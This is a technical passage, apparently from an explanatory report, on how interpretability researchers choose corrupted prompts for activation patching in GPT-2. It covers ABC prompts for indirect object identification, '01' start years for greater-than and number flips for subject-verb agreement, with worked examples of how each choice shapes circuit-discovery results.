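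The 87% figure describes 26 heads together with all 12 MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left intact. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, came at least as close to the full model, with a gap of 0.1. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. To check for omissions, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. When they chose the heads at random or by class, the results stayed close, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads that produced gaps of up to 3.09.

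An average logit difference also gives little information about the rare prompts that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines these prompts separately, 640 out of 60,000, and tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's wrong choice of the subject's name as well as its right answers.

### Where an ABC prompt falls on the scale

Reversing the roles of the two names in the prompt should change the logit difference from about 3.5 to about −3.5. An ABC prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the two names should get similar logits. The more common name in a pair may get a higher logit, but with random names the difference should average about zero.

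An experiment by Vaidvanathan and colleagues supports this. They replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, at every position, with those from the paired ABC prompt, and the logit difference fell by an average of 3.68 over 1,000 pairs. Both prompts end in "to", so once every head has its output from the ABC run, the computation at the last position is the same as on the ABC prompt. The drop of 3.68 is therefore the whole gap between the average logit differences of the two prompt types. If the clean average is 3.56, as in Wang and colleagues' larger sample, the ABC prompts average about −0.12, which is consistent with zero given the margin of error of 0.15.

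The location of this endpoint changes what a score on the 0-to-1 scale means. The table assumes a clean logit difference of 3.5.

| Logit difference after patching | Score with a name swap (corrupted value −3.5) | Score with an ABC prompt (corrupted value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −3.5 | 0 | −1 |

A score below 0 with an ABC prompt, or below 0.5 with a swap, means that the model prefers the subject's name.

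However, changing the endpoint doesn't necessarily change how important a component looks. Suppose a head adds 0.7 to the logit difference by copying the right name. Noising it from a name swap turns this into −0.7, a drop of 1.4, or 20% of the range of 7. Noising it from an ABC prompt removes the 0.7, or 20% of the range of 3.5. The raw drops differ by a factor of two but the scaled effects are equal, so only the scaled effects are comparable between studies that use different corruptions.

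Rescaling cannot remove the difference in effects for a head that only detects repetition, because noising from an ABC prompt can find such a head, unlike noising from a name swap.

Scaled effects can also exceed 1 with ABC prompts. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched only the 26 circuit heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75, or 1.29 times the drop from patching all 144 heads. Patching the circuit reduced the logit difference more than patching every head on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The clean average was 3.56, so a drop of 4.75 would leave the logit difference at about −1.2, and the model would prefer the subject's name. The other heads were still processing the clean prompt, in which that name occurs twice, which may be why they favoured it.

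### ABC prompts and the direction of patching

With ABC prompts, noising and denoising give very different rankings of the heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both for all 144 heads and found a rank correlation of 0.509, compared with 0.919 for a name swap. Their results for five heads show how large the differences are. The values are changes in logit difference, and a positive value means that the head supports the right answer.

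| Head | Class | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 | −0.02 |
| 5.5 | induction | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 4.11 | previous token | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Denoising ranks head 9.9 first because its clean output carries "Mary" directly into a run that otherwise lacks it. Noising ranks it only twelfth because other heads make up for most of its loss in the clean run. The early heads rank higher under noising than under denoising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that an ABC prompt has no repeated name for these heads to work on. Another, simpler obstacle to denoising them is that their clean output indicates which slot the later heads should avoid, but the slots in the ABC run contain "Alice" and "Bob", so avoiding one cannot produce "Mary".

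They define the interaction effect of a head as its noising effect minus its denoising effect:

interaction = LD(clean) − LD(clean run, head from ABC) − LD(ABC run, head from clean) + LD(ABC)

For head 9.9 this is 0.29 − 2.58 ≈ −2.28. They prove that the size of the interaction cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the head's output, how far it moves the information that bypasses the head, and how sharply the response of the later layers curves. If the later layers responded linearly, the interaction would be zero for any pair of prompts. In real models they don't, so prompts that differ more, as clean and ABC prompts do, allow a larger gap between noising and denoising.

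This matters most for the induction heads. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, noising from a name swap would leave all four of them outside the 26 highest-ranked heads, including head 5.5, which ranks second with ABC prompts. They conclude that these heads are visible because of the ABC prompt. The result probably depends on the kind of swap, though. Induction heads carry the position of the repeated name, and exchanging the names throughout the sentence leaves that position unchanged. Replacing only S2 with the indirect object changes it, so noising from that swap should detect these heads.

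### Replacing only the repeated name

A common variant keeps the first two names and replaces only S2. The clean prompt becomes "When John and Mary went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats, and the logit difference should again be near zero, this time because "John" and "Mary" are both plausible answers.

This variant leaves all tokens and activations before S2 unchanged. The previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 act at the word after S1, where the clean and corrupted runs are identical, so patching them there has exactly zero effect. With this variant, the last step of Wang and colleagues' search would have found nothing. That step worked because their ABC prompts also replaced S1.

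However, denoising is more informative when the prompt keeps both original names. If a researcher restores the clean output of the S-inhibition heads, the name movers can again avoid "John" and copy "Mary", since both names are in the prompt. Heads that steer attention should therefore have a larger effect than when all three names are new. With three new names, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured denoising effects of only −0.02 to 0.25 for the S-inhibition heads.

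The 2025 MIB benchmark uses this variant as its ABC prompt. The table shows which of the benchmark's two tracks uses each corrupted version.

| Version | Names, in order | Right answer | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Nick, John, Nick | John | both |
| ABC | Nick, John, Bob | none | circuit localization |
| First two names exchanged | John, Nick, Nick | John | causal variable localization |
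| S2 replaced by the indirect object | Nick, John, John | Nick | causal variable localization |
| Both of these changes | John, Nick, John | Nick | causal variable localization |
| New names, in the same four patterns | for example, Max, Fred, Max | for example, Fred | neither |

In the circuit localization track, a submission ranks the model's components or connections, or lists those in the circuit. The benchmark replaces activations outside the circuit with those from the paired ABC prompt, rather than with averages, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. The ABC prompt has the same opening clause as the clean prompt, so omitting what the previous token heads compute there does not lower a circuit's score. The track therefore tests for the components that use the repeated name from S2 onwards, but not for the earlier step that helps the model recognise the repetition.

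### ABC prompts in 2026

ABC prompts remain a common choice for this task, but researchers no longer always use the name for the same corruption. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replace all three names, as in the original form. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) replace only S2. They call the result the canonical ABC variant of Wang and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues replaced every name.

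Rai and colleagues also apply their rule to reworded prompts, including both orders of the first two names, a passive version ("John was given drink by"), a version with letters instead of names ("Person X"), and one with an extra sentence. In a version with three people, an opening clause about Mary, John and Sam is followed by "John and Mary gave a drink to". Two names occur twice, so the researchers replace both in the second clause.

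The rule doesn't remove the repetition from every version. In one, the added words mention Mary a second time (she "was talking on the phone"), so both names occur twice in the clean prompt. Replacing the second "John" leaves "Mary", the correct answer, as the only repeated name. A model that suppresses repeated names should now give "John" a higher logit than "Mary", so the corrupted logit difference should be negative instead of near zero. The same rule therefore produces a different contrast here than in the ordinary ABC prompt.

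Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one version of the prompt stays faithful on another, using seven pairs of versions in each of three models. The circuits transferred in both directions in 3 of the 21 comparisons, in only one direction in 14 and in neither in 4. They interpret the failures as evidence that the model processes different wordings differently. For pairs that include the version with the extra sentence, transfer could also fail partly because the corrupted prompt removes different information in that version.

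Mean ablation within a template is also still in use. *ObserverBench* (2026) tests how well researchers can predict the effects of removing heads. It replaces the outputs of the name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers at the last word with averages over reference prompts from the same template. Removing whole groups of heads this way reproduces the known backup behaviour.

The same prompts may persist partly because they are convenient. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt pairs for indirect object identification as freely available, and calls the difficulty of constructing pairs for other data a practical bottleneck. Eleven of the 13 discovery algorithms in its library need such pairs, and the other two work from clean prompts alone.

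Some experiments need a corrupted prompt with a definite answer, and an ABC prompt has none. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) fills each template twice, with the two names swapped. The logit difference between the names then favours the right answer on one prompt and the wrong answer on the other. The study had already used this arrangement for a task about true and false statements, and swapping the names let it apply the same measure to GPT-2 small.

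## "01" years for greater-than

In the greater-than task, the information to corrupt is a number instead of a name. Hanna and colleagues made each corrupted prompt by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01, so that "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" became "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". Completing the sentence still requires a comparison, but nearly every two-digit ending now comes after the start year. The corrupted prompt therefore contrasts strongly with the original when the original start year is late in the century, but almost not at all when it is early.

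### Years that GPT-2 reads as two tokens

Each clean prompt combines a noun, a century and a start year. Hanna and colleagues chose the 120 nouns, such as "siege", "marriage" and "voyage", with the help of FrameNet, a database of word meanings. The first two digits of the year, which give the century, range from 11 to 17, and the last two range from 02 to 98.

These limits come mostly from excluding single-token years, which are multiples of 100 and common recent years. In ordinary text, GPT-2's tokenizer never splits 1700 into "17" and "00", so the model is not trained to predict "00" after "17". Hanna and colleagues also removed the lowest and highest remaining start year in each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer that occurs as a separate token in ordinary text. If 00 is the only single-token year in a century, this removes 01 and 99 and leaves 02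 to 98.

The same limits make 01 the lowest possible replacement. Changing 1741 to 1700 would shorten the prompt by one token, while changing it to 1701 replaces only one token and keeps the length the same. Because no clean prompt has a start year ending in 01, the clean and corrupted prompts always differ.

The description of the dataset isn't entirely consistent. Hanna and colleagues say they tested the model's behaviour on 10,000 prompts using 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899, but centuries 11 to 17 contain at most 7 × 97 = 679 start years. The range from 1000 to 1899 probably applies to that test.

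GPT-2 small's most probable answer was a valid year on every prompt. Its probabilities rose sharply just after the start year and fell 15 to 20 years later. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the model has learned how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages tend to last. On an 01 prompt, the model should therefore favour the first two decades of the century rather than treat all later years as equally likely.

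### How much contrast 01 provides

If a component normally raises the scores of years after 41, replacing its activation with the one from the 01 prompt should make it raise the scores of years after 01, including 02 to 41, which are wrong for the clean prompt. The patch therefore introduces a specific error as well as removing the correct information.

The years 02 to 41 are valid answers only to the corrupted prompt. The years 42 to 99 are valid for both prompts, and 00 and 01 are valid for neither. Hanna and colleagues advise that a corrupted prompt should differ from the clean one by only one or two tokens, belong to the same kind of task, and have a distinct correct answer. The 01 prompt meets the first two conditions but only partly meets the third, because every valid answer to the clean prompt is also valid for the corrupted one.

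An idealised example shows how the contrast depends on the start year. Suppose that on the 01 prompt the model spreads its probability evenly over the 98 years from 02 to 99. For a clean start year YY, 99 − YY of these years are valid and YY − 1 are not. Scoring the corrupted output by the clean prompt's rule gives a probability difference of:

(99 − YY)/98 − (YY − 1)/98 = (100 − 2 × YY)/98

The last column of the table compares this with a perfect clean score of 1.

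| Clean start year | Valid years | Invalid years | Probability difference on the 01 prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02 | 97 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 79 | 19 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 41 | 58 | 40 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 70 | 29 | 69 | −0.41 | 1.41 |
| 98 | 1 | 97 | −0.98 | 1.98 |

Patching the whole model would lower the score by only 0.02 when the start year is 02, so no component could look important there, but the score could fall by almost 2 when the start year is 98. The possible drop averages 1 across start years from 02 to 98, and years from 50 onwards account for about three quarters of the total. A ranking of components by average effect therefore mostly reflects their effect on prompts with start years late in the century.

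GPT-2 small concentrates its probability more than this. If it spread its probability on the 01 prompt evenly over the 20 years from 02 to 21, the corrupted score would be −1 for every start year from 21 onwards, and the gap would be 2. For a start year of 02, the gap would be only 0.1. The model probably falls between these two cases, so the range of start years with little contrast is narrower than the table suggests, but it doesn't disappear.

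Small clean–corrupted gaps can inflate a circuit's error score when researchers score each prompt separately. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measure a circuit's unfaithfulness by dividing its error by the full model's clean–corrupted gap. They found that extremely bad scores usually came from prompts where this gap was close to zero, including on greater-than in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In the idealised example, the same error of 0.05 in a circuit's probability difference gives an unfaithfulness of about 2.5 for start year 02 and 0.03 for start year 98. Wu and colleagues conclude that comparing such scores between prompts doesn't show which circuit reproduces the model better.

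### The circuit that 01 prompts identified

Hanna and colleagues searched for the circuit by path patching, working backwards from the logits. They ran the search on a smaller set of 490 prompts and measured how much each patch changed the probability difference. They patched components at the last token, the only position from which a component can affect the prediction directly.

| Receiver | Main contributors |
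|---|---|
| Logits | MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11; head 9.1 |
| MLP 11 | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| MLP 10 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| MLP 9 | MLP 8; head 9.1 |
| MLP 8 | heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 |

The MLPs at the last token have no direct access to the start year, so attention heads move that information to the last token. These heads attend to the start year's last two digits, and their output raises the score of that number. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of the years after it, while MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the next 50 years.

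MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs. Replacing its direct contribution to the logits with the one from the 01 prompt lowered performance by 14%, while replacing its contribution to the later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, replacing the direct contribution had the larger effect, lowering performance by 56%, compared with 16% for the contribution through later MLPs.

The table has seven heads, but Hanna and colleagues include an eighth, 6.1, on a poster about the same work. In the paper, they describe 6.1 as one of two extra heads that the model needs for the related task of continuing a sequence of years.

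Hanna and colleagues then traced how the heads obtain the start year. They get it mainly from MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, acting at the position of the year's last two digits. Patching the heads' values at that position with 01 activations disrupted the circuit completely. Patching their queries and keys, which determine where they attend, reduced performance by 15%.

That 15% is evidence of a side effect of using 01. Ideally, a head that fetches the start year would attend to it equally whatever its value, but Hanna and colleagues show that head 7.10 attends rather weakly to 01. Part of the patching effect may therefore come from weaker attention to the year rather than from its lower value. They also found that the embeddings of 02 to 09 cluster separately from those of later years. The token "01" probably belongs to that cluster, since it also begins with a zero. If so, the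 corruption replaces a typical two-digit number with an unusual one.

Hanna and colleagues patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 separately and found that most had almost no effect. No single neuron computes greater-than, but the ten most important ones together produce a rough version of it. The fourth most important makes a fairly constant contribution, upweighting later years for every start year. Since patching it had an effect, it must either behave differently at 01 than at most other years or vary more than this description suggests.

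### Testing the circuit against 01 prompts

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran the paths inside it on the clean prompt and all other paths on the 01 prompt. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's 81.7%. When they added the earlier components that supply the start year to the circuit, the difference was 71.5%.

They also reversed the arrangement, giving the circuit the 01 prompt and the rest of the model the clean one. The probability difference fell to −36.6%. If the model put all its probability on two-digit years, this would mean about 68% on invalid years and 32% on valid ones. The corrupted circuit still influences the answer, steering it towards years that the clean prompt excludes, as an intact circuit should when the start year is 01.

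The circuit's size alone did not explain the result. Hanna and colleagues tried other circuits with a similar number of components in similar layers. These performed very poorly if they contained none of the original circuit's heads or none of its MLPs, and improved with each additional component they shared with it.

The 72.7% averages easy and hard cases. With a start year of 05, the components outside the circuit receive a prompt whose correct answers are nearly all valid for the clean prompt too, so even an empty circuit would score well. With a start year of 90, those components push the answer strongly towards invalid years. Reporting the score separately for early and late start years would show how much of it depends on the circuit.

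The corrupted baseline also affects how faithful a circuit appears. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) scores whole circuits on the usual scale from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean). If the 01 prompts had an average probability difference of 0, as in the even-spread example, the circuit's 72.7% would give a faithfulness of 72.7/81.7 = 0.89. If the model instead favoured the 20 years after 01, the average would be about −80%, and the faithfulness would be (72.7 + 80)/(81.7 + 80) = 0.94.

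Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on prompts where an event "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges such as "$ 1741 to $ 17". On sequences of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, but this rose to 90.3% after they added MLP 7 and two heads.

GPT-2 small also used the circuit in a case where it gave the wrong answer. After "The war lasted from the year 741 BC to the year 7", the end year should be a smaller number, but the model still favoured larger ones. Patching the circuit's components improved performance here, because the corruption pushes the answer towards smaller numbers regardless of which answer is correct. Whether a component appears to help or harm therefore depends on the task's scoring rule.

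### What the 01 prompt keeps the same

The two prompts in each pair have the same noun, century and wording. Patching therefore cannot find components that only copy the century, estimate how long a war usually lasts, or predict that a two-digit number comes next, even though the model needs some of these components to answer.

Patching with "01" years also cannot find the components that detect when a comparison is needed. GPT-2 small doesn't make this comparison after every pair of numbers. After "1741 is smaller than 17", for example, it repeats "41", and Hanna and colleagues found that the model used a different set of heads and MLPs for such prompts. Studying what triggers the greater-than circuit would require a pair of prompts with different wording but the same start year.

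Some components may also make late years more likely whatever the start year is. The interpretability company Goodfire found features like this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which traced the task without a corrupted prompt. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. The transcoder is a separate network that approximates the MLPs' outputs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then ranked the features by their contribution to the likely answers on a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

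The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" boosted years above about 12, especially those above 60, largely regardless of the start year. Such a feature helps the model avoid early years on most prompts, but it would do the same on an 01 prompt, so patching would show little effect. This evidence about the MLPs is only suggestive, because the transcoder approximates them, Goodfire selected the features from one prompt, and the texts that activate this feature most strongly suggest that it depends more on earlier years than its effect on the answers indicates.

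Goodfire also found a feature that makes even years more likely and odd years less likely when the start year is odd. Another feature responds to some start years ending in 1 and makes answers ending in 2 more likely. Changing 41 to 01 keeps the parity and the last digit the same, so these features' activations might hardly change, while changing 42 to 01 alters both. But these features raise valid and invalid years alike, so their effect would barely show in the probability difference in either case.

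### Other replacement years

A researcher could instead use a later year than 01, or a random year for each prompt. The table shows the results for a clean start year of 41 if the model spreads its probability evenly over all the years the corrupted prompt allows.

| Corrupted start year | Years allowed | Probability difference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 02–99 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 21–99 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
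| 40 | 41–99 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 60 | 61–99 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random (02–98, except 41) | varies | 0.80 on average | 0.20 on average |

On this measure, 01 gives the largest gap of any two-token replacement, whatever the clean start year. A random year gives a gap about a quarter as large on average, because more than half of the possible replacements are later than 41 and produce no gap.

A corrupted prompt with a later year than "01" needs a different measure. If the clean prompt starts in 41 and the corrupted one in 60, only the clean prompt allows the years 42 to 60. The total probability of those years should therefore be high on the clean prompt and low on the corrupted one. That total or KL divergence would detect the change, but the usual probability difference would miss it because 61 to 99 are valid for both prompts.

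Using both directions would help separate the comparison from any peculiarities of 01. A component that enforces the start year should matter whether the replacement is earlier or later. Patching it from a 01 prompt raises the probability of invalid years, while patching it from a 60 prompt lowers the probability of some valid ones. A component that responds mainly to the zero at the start of "01" should have much less effect when the replacement is 60. Random years would also reduce the influence of 01's peculiarities, but their weaker contrast would require more prompts or a more sensitive measure. Zhang and Nanda also tested adding Gaussian noise instead of choosing a year.

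For the multiple-choice tasks in MIB, Mueller and colleagues give an example question with nine corrupted versions, which change the object, its colour, the answer letters or the position of the answer, alone or in combination. A greater-than dataset could similarly offer several contrasts by pairing each clean prompt with an 01 year, a later year and a random year.

### A shifted interval in Certified Circuits

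*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) uses a corruption that changes the task. The clean prompt gives a start year, and only the year immediately after it counts as correct. In the paper's example, the war starts in 1799, the correct answer is 1800 and the wrong answer is 1840. The corrupted prompt shifts the interval so that 1840 becomes the natural continuation, presumably by starting the war in 1839.

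In the original task, 1840 would be an acceptable end year for a war that began in 1799. Here a circuit has to prefer the next number to a later one, and a mechanism for counting upwards could do that without any greater-than comparison. The prompt also stops before the century, so the model has to supply the whole year. 1800 is also a multiple of 100, one of the single-token years that Hanna and colleagues excluded.

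Anani and colleagues also use a different measure, which counts an answer as correct only if the right token has the highest score. A circuit that spread its probability over many later years could fail this test despite doing very well on the original probability difference, and a circuit that always added one could pass it.

Their method is designed to find circuits that stay the same when the set of prompts changes slightly. They delete prompts at random, run an existing discovery method on the rest, repeat this 1,000 times, and keep only the connections that the existing method selects consistently. For greater-than, the resulting circuit contained 1% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections and answered every test prompt correctly, while the existing method alone needed 4%.

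They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to 50 prompts would not change whether each certified connection is included in the circuit. They used 100 prompts to find the circuit, so switching every pair from the shifted interval to 01 years would replace all 100, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The circuit is stable for their version of the task, but this doesn't show that 01 prompts would identify the same one.

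### Which corruption recent work uses

Most recent work that specifies a corruption for this task still uses 01. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov generated 1,000 sentences with the original code and also used 01 in the price and sequence versions. They introduced EAP-IG, which uses the model's gradients (how sensitive its output is to small changes) to estimate the effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once. The estimate depends directly on the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations, so a connection from a component that ignores the start year gets a score of zero here too.

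*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) pairs "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" with the same sentence starting in 1301. The dataset lists 64 to 99 as right answers and 00 to 63 as wrong ones. Both prompts omit "the year" before the final "13", but the contrast is the same.

Other work on the task differs in how it scores the output or which heads it assigns to the circuit. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts. It measures the total probability of the valid years without subtracting that of the invalid ones, and divides each head's effect by the clean–corrupted gap. Its greater-than circuit has six heads, including 0.1, 1.5 and 9.1, and it places the later heads in layers 9 to 11. Hanna and colleagues' published circuit has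 no heads in layers 10 or 11, and most of its heads are in layers 5 to 8. *IBCircuit* (2026) tests its discovery method on greater-than and indirect object identification because earlier studies had published circuits for both that it could compare against. Such comparisons depend on which version of the published circuit researchers use as the reference.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components without corrupted prompts. It rewords each clean prompt in five ways, calculates how the task's score would respond to small changes in the model's weights, and looks for patterns that many prompts share. It identifies heads 9.1 and 10.7 as the main ones specialised for numerical comparison. Only head 9.1 is also in the original circuit, and since this method finds it without corrupted prompts, its role does not depend on the choice of 01.

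They still use 01 prompts to evaluate the rankings, and describe the corruption as removing the lower bound. It actually lowers the bound to 01, and GPT-2 small's preference for years soon after the start year should shift with it. A ranking scores well on this test by including heads that respond to that change. Including a head that favours late years on every prompt adds little to the score.

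## Flipped subject number for subject-verb agreement

A number flip changes the subject noun from singular to plural, or from plural to singular, and keeps every other word. For example, "The key to the cabinets" becomes "The keys to the cabinets", so the correct verb changes from "is" to "are". The correct verb for each prompt is wrong for the other, which gives a clear contrast for any noun. In the greater-than task, by contrast, the effect of substituting a year ending in 01 depends on the original start year. Finlayson and colleagues called the number flip the swap-number intervention.

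### The total effect of a flip

Their basic measure is the ratio of two verb probabilities. For a singular subject, it is:

y = p(plural verb) / p(singular verb)

A value below 1 means that the model prefers the right form. The researchers keep the same fraction after the flip, when the plural verb has become the right one, so y should then be above 1. The total effect is the relative change:

total effect = (y after the flip / y before the flip) − 1

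Suppose that after "The key to the cabinets" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.02, so y is 0.1. After "The keys to the cabinets" it gives "is" 0.01 and "are" 0.30, so y is 30. The total effect is 30/0.1 − 1 = 299.

Starting from the plural prompt gives the same result. The wrong form is now "is", so the ratio begins at 0.01/0.30, or 1/30, and rises to 0.20/0.02, or 10. Dividing 10 by 1/30 and subtracting 1 again gives 299. The order doesn't matter because the total effect depends only on the product of two margins, where a margin is the right form's probability divided by the wrong form's:

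total effect = singular margin × plural margin − 1 = 10 × 30 − 1 = 299

The two margins can be very different because a model may favour one verb form regardless of the subject. The margins of 10 and 30 could come from a model that favours the matching verb by a factor of 17.3 for both singular and plural subjects, but also favours plural verbs overall by a factor of 1.73. That overall preference lowers the singular margin to 17.3/1.73 = 10 and raises the plural margin to 17.3 × 1.73 = 30. It cancels when the two margins are multiplied, so the total effect measures only the response to the subject's number.

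An extreme case occurs early in training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that, after 512 training steps, Pythia models still preferred singular verbs whether the subject was singular or plural. A model with a singular margin of 20 and a plural margin of 1/20 would look excellent on singular prompts, but its total effect would be 0.

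In GPT-2, by contrast, Finlayson and colleagues found larger margins for plural subjects in every sentence structure, whatever the attractor's number. They suggest that the plural form may be the model's default, since English adds an ending to present-tense verbs only in the third person singular.

### The effect of one component

The natural indirect effect is the relative change in y when one component takes its value from the flipped prompt, as in Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias. "Natural" means the value comes from a real prompt instead of being a constant such as zero.

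If a neuron's value from the "keys" prompt raises y on the "key" prompt from 0.1 to 0.15, its indirect effect is 0.15/0.1 − 1 = 0.5. Because ratios multiply instead of adding, this effect is not negligible even though the total effect is 299. About fourteen neurons that each independently multiplied y by 1.5 would produce the total effect. On a logarithmic scale, this neuron contributes about 7% of the change (ln 1.5 / ln 300).

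Unlike the total effect, the indirect effect can depend on whether the starting prompt is singular or plural, because putting the same neuron's singular value into the plural prompt requires a different run of the model. In that run, the wrong-to-right ratio might rise from 1/30 to 1/25, an indirect effect of only 0.2.

These two runs are also the two directions of patching, noising and denoising. Running the "key" prompt with one activation from the "keys" prompt is noising if the singular prompt is the clean one and denoising if the plural prompt is the clean one. A dataset that includes each pair in both orders therefore covers both directions, but averaging over the orders hides any difference between noising and denoising.

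### Results for six sentence structures

Finlayson and colleagues generated sentences from templates so that word combinations memorised from the training data would matter less, and sampled 300 prompts for each structure. They tested five sizes of GPT-2, from the six-layer DistilGPT-2 to the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. They also tested Transformer-XL, a left-to-right model designed for long contexts, and XLNet, which learns by predicting words in many different orders.

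| Structure | Example with the right verb | Between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete confuses | nothing |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | nothing |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | one adverb |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | two adverbs and "and" |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | phrase with an attractor |
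| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | clause with an attractor |

In the second structure, the verb agrees with "lawyers", and the attractor, "friend", comes before the subject. A plural attractor there greatly reduced the margin for singular subjects and greatly increased it for plural ones.

When the subject and verb were adjacent, the average total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on model size. Vig and colleagues' total effects for gender bias were all below 250. Adverbs raised the total effects, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming, while attractors lowered them. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects, and in sentences with adverbs, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 small had the largest. Models with random weights had effects close to zero.

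The scale of the total effect exaggerates differences between models. The natural logarithm of the total effect plus 1 equals the sum of the logit differences on the two prompts. These differences therefore add up to 6.9 for a pair with a total effect of 1,000 and to 8.5 for a pair with a total effect of 5,000. A few very confident predictions can also dominate an average of ratios. For example, two pairs with total effects of 100 and 9,900 average 5,000.

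Finlayson and colleagues selected the 5% of neurons with the largest indirect effects in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, these effects kept rising towards the last layer when nothing separated the subject and verb. When even one word separated them, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Larger GPT-2 models had the same patterns, but with smaller peaks spread over more layers. Structures with similar syntax also shared more of their important neurons, most clearly in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium.

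Finlayson and colleagues interpret the two patterns as two mechanisms, but the position they patched may explain part of the difference. Their results for the six-layer DistilGPT-2 run from layer 0 to layer 6, so layer 0 is presumably the embeddings. These differ between the prompts only at the subject, so a peak at layer 0 must come from patching there. If the verb comes right after the subject, GPT-2 predicts it from the subject's position, and neurons in the last layer can still affect the answer. If other words come between them, GPT-2 predicts the verb from a later position. Patching the last layer at the subject then has no effect, because no attention head follows that could carry the change to the later position.

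XLNet had one pattern for all structures, with effects falling to zero in the last layer even when the subject and verb were adjacent. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that training on many word orders prevented it from developing separate mechanisms. Another possible reason is that XLNet predicts each word at that word's own position, so it never predicts the verb from the subject's position. However, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) found two patterns in BERT-type models too. These models also predict a masked word at its own position, so the position of the prediction is unlikely to fully explain XLNet's single pattern.

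The effects of GPT-2 small's attention heads were inconsistent across sentence structures. Head 11.11 had the most consistently positive effect, but it was small. Head 10.9 had a negative effect in most structures with words between the subject and verb, and no strong effect in structures without them. For most structures the effects of all the heads summed to about zero, so Finlayson and colleagues warn that these effects may be noise. Setting heads to zero gave more consistent results and always implicated head 0.10, which attends to the second word of the prompt.

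Later researchers used number flips to find influential heads in other models, so this corruption doesn't prevent researchers from finding such heads. The results may differ because the researchers patched different things. A head may attend to the subject equally whether it is singular or plural, and differ only in what it copies from there. Patching its attention weights would then have no effect, while patching its output could flip the verb's number. Finlayson and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on attention weights, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they patched the weights.

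### Which noun to change

"The key to the cabinets" has two nouns, and a researcher can change the number of either or both. The table shows the possible prompts, with logit differences between "is" and "are" from an invented model. In this model, a singular subject adds 3 to the difference and a plural subject adds −3, while a singular attractor adds 1 and a plural attractor adds −1.

| Prompt | Edit | Right verb | Do the nouns match in number? | Logit difference |
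|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets | none (clean prompt) | is | no | 2 |
| The keys to the cabinets | subject flipped | are | yes | −4 |
| The key to the cabinet | attractor flipped | is | yes | 4 |
| The keys to the cabinet | both flipped | are | no | −2 |
| The door to the cabinets | another singular noun | is | no | 2 |

Flipping the subject's number traces the information that should determine the verb. It also changes whether the subject and the attractor noun match in number, so a component that detects a mismatch could also have an effect. Finlayson et al. and Yao et al. both used this flip and kept the attractor the same within each pair.

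Flipping the attractor's number helps trace how the attractor influences the verb. The right answer remains "is", so the corrupted prompt can have a higher logit difference than the clean one, as it does here. If the attractor has little influence, the two logit differences are nearly equal and the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes unstable, as with the name swap that leaves the right answer unchanged. Patching at the subject's position has no effect with this flip, because the activations over "The key to the" are identical in both runs.

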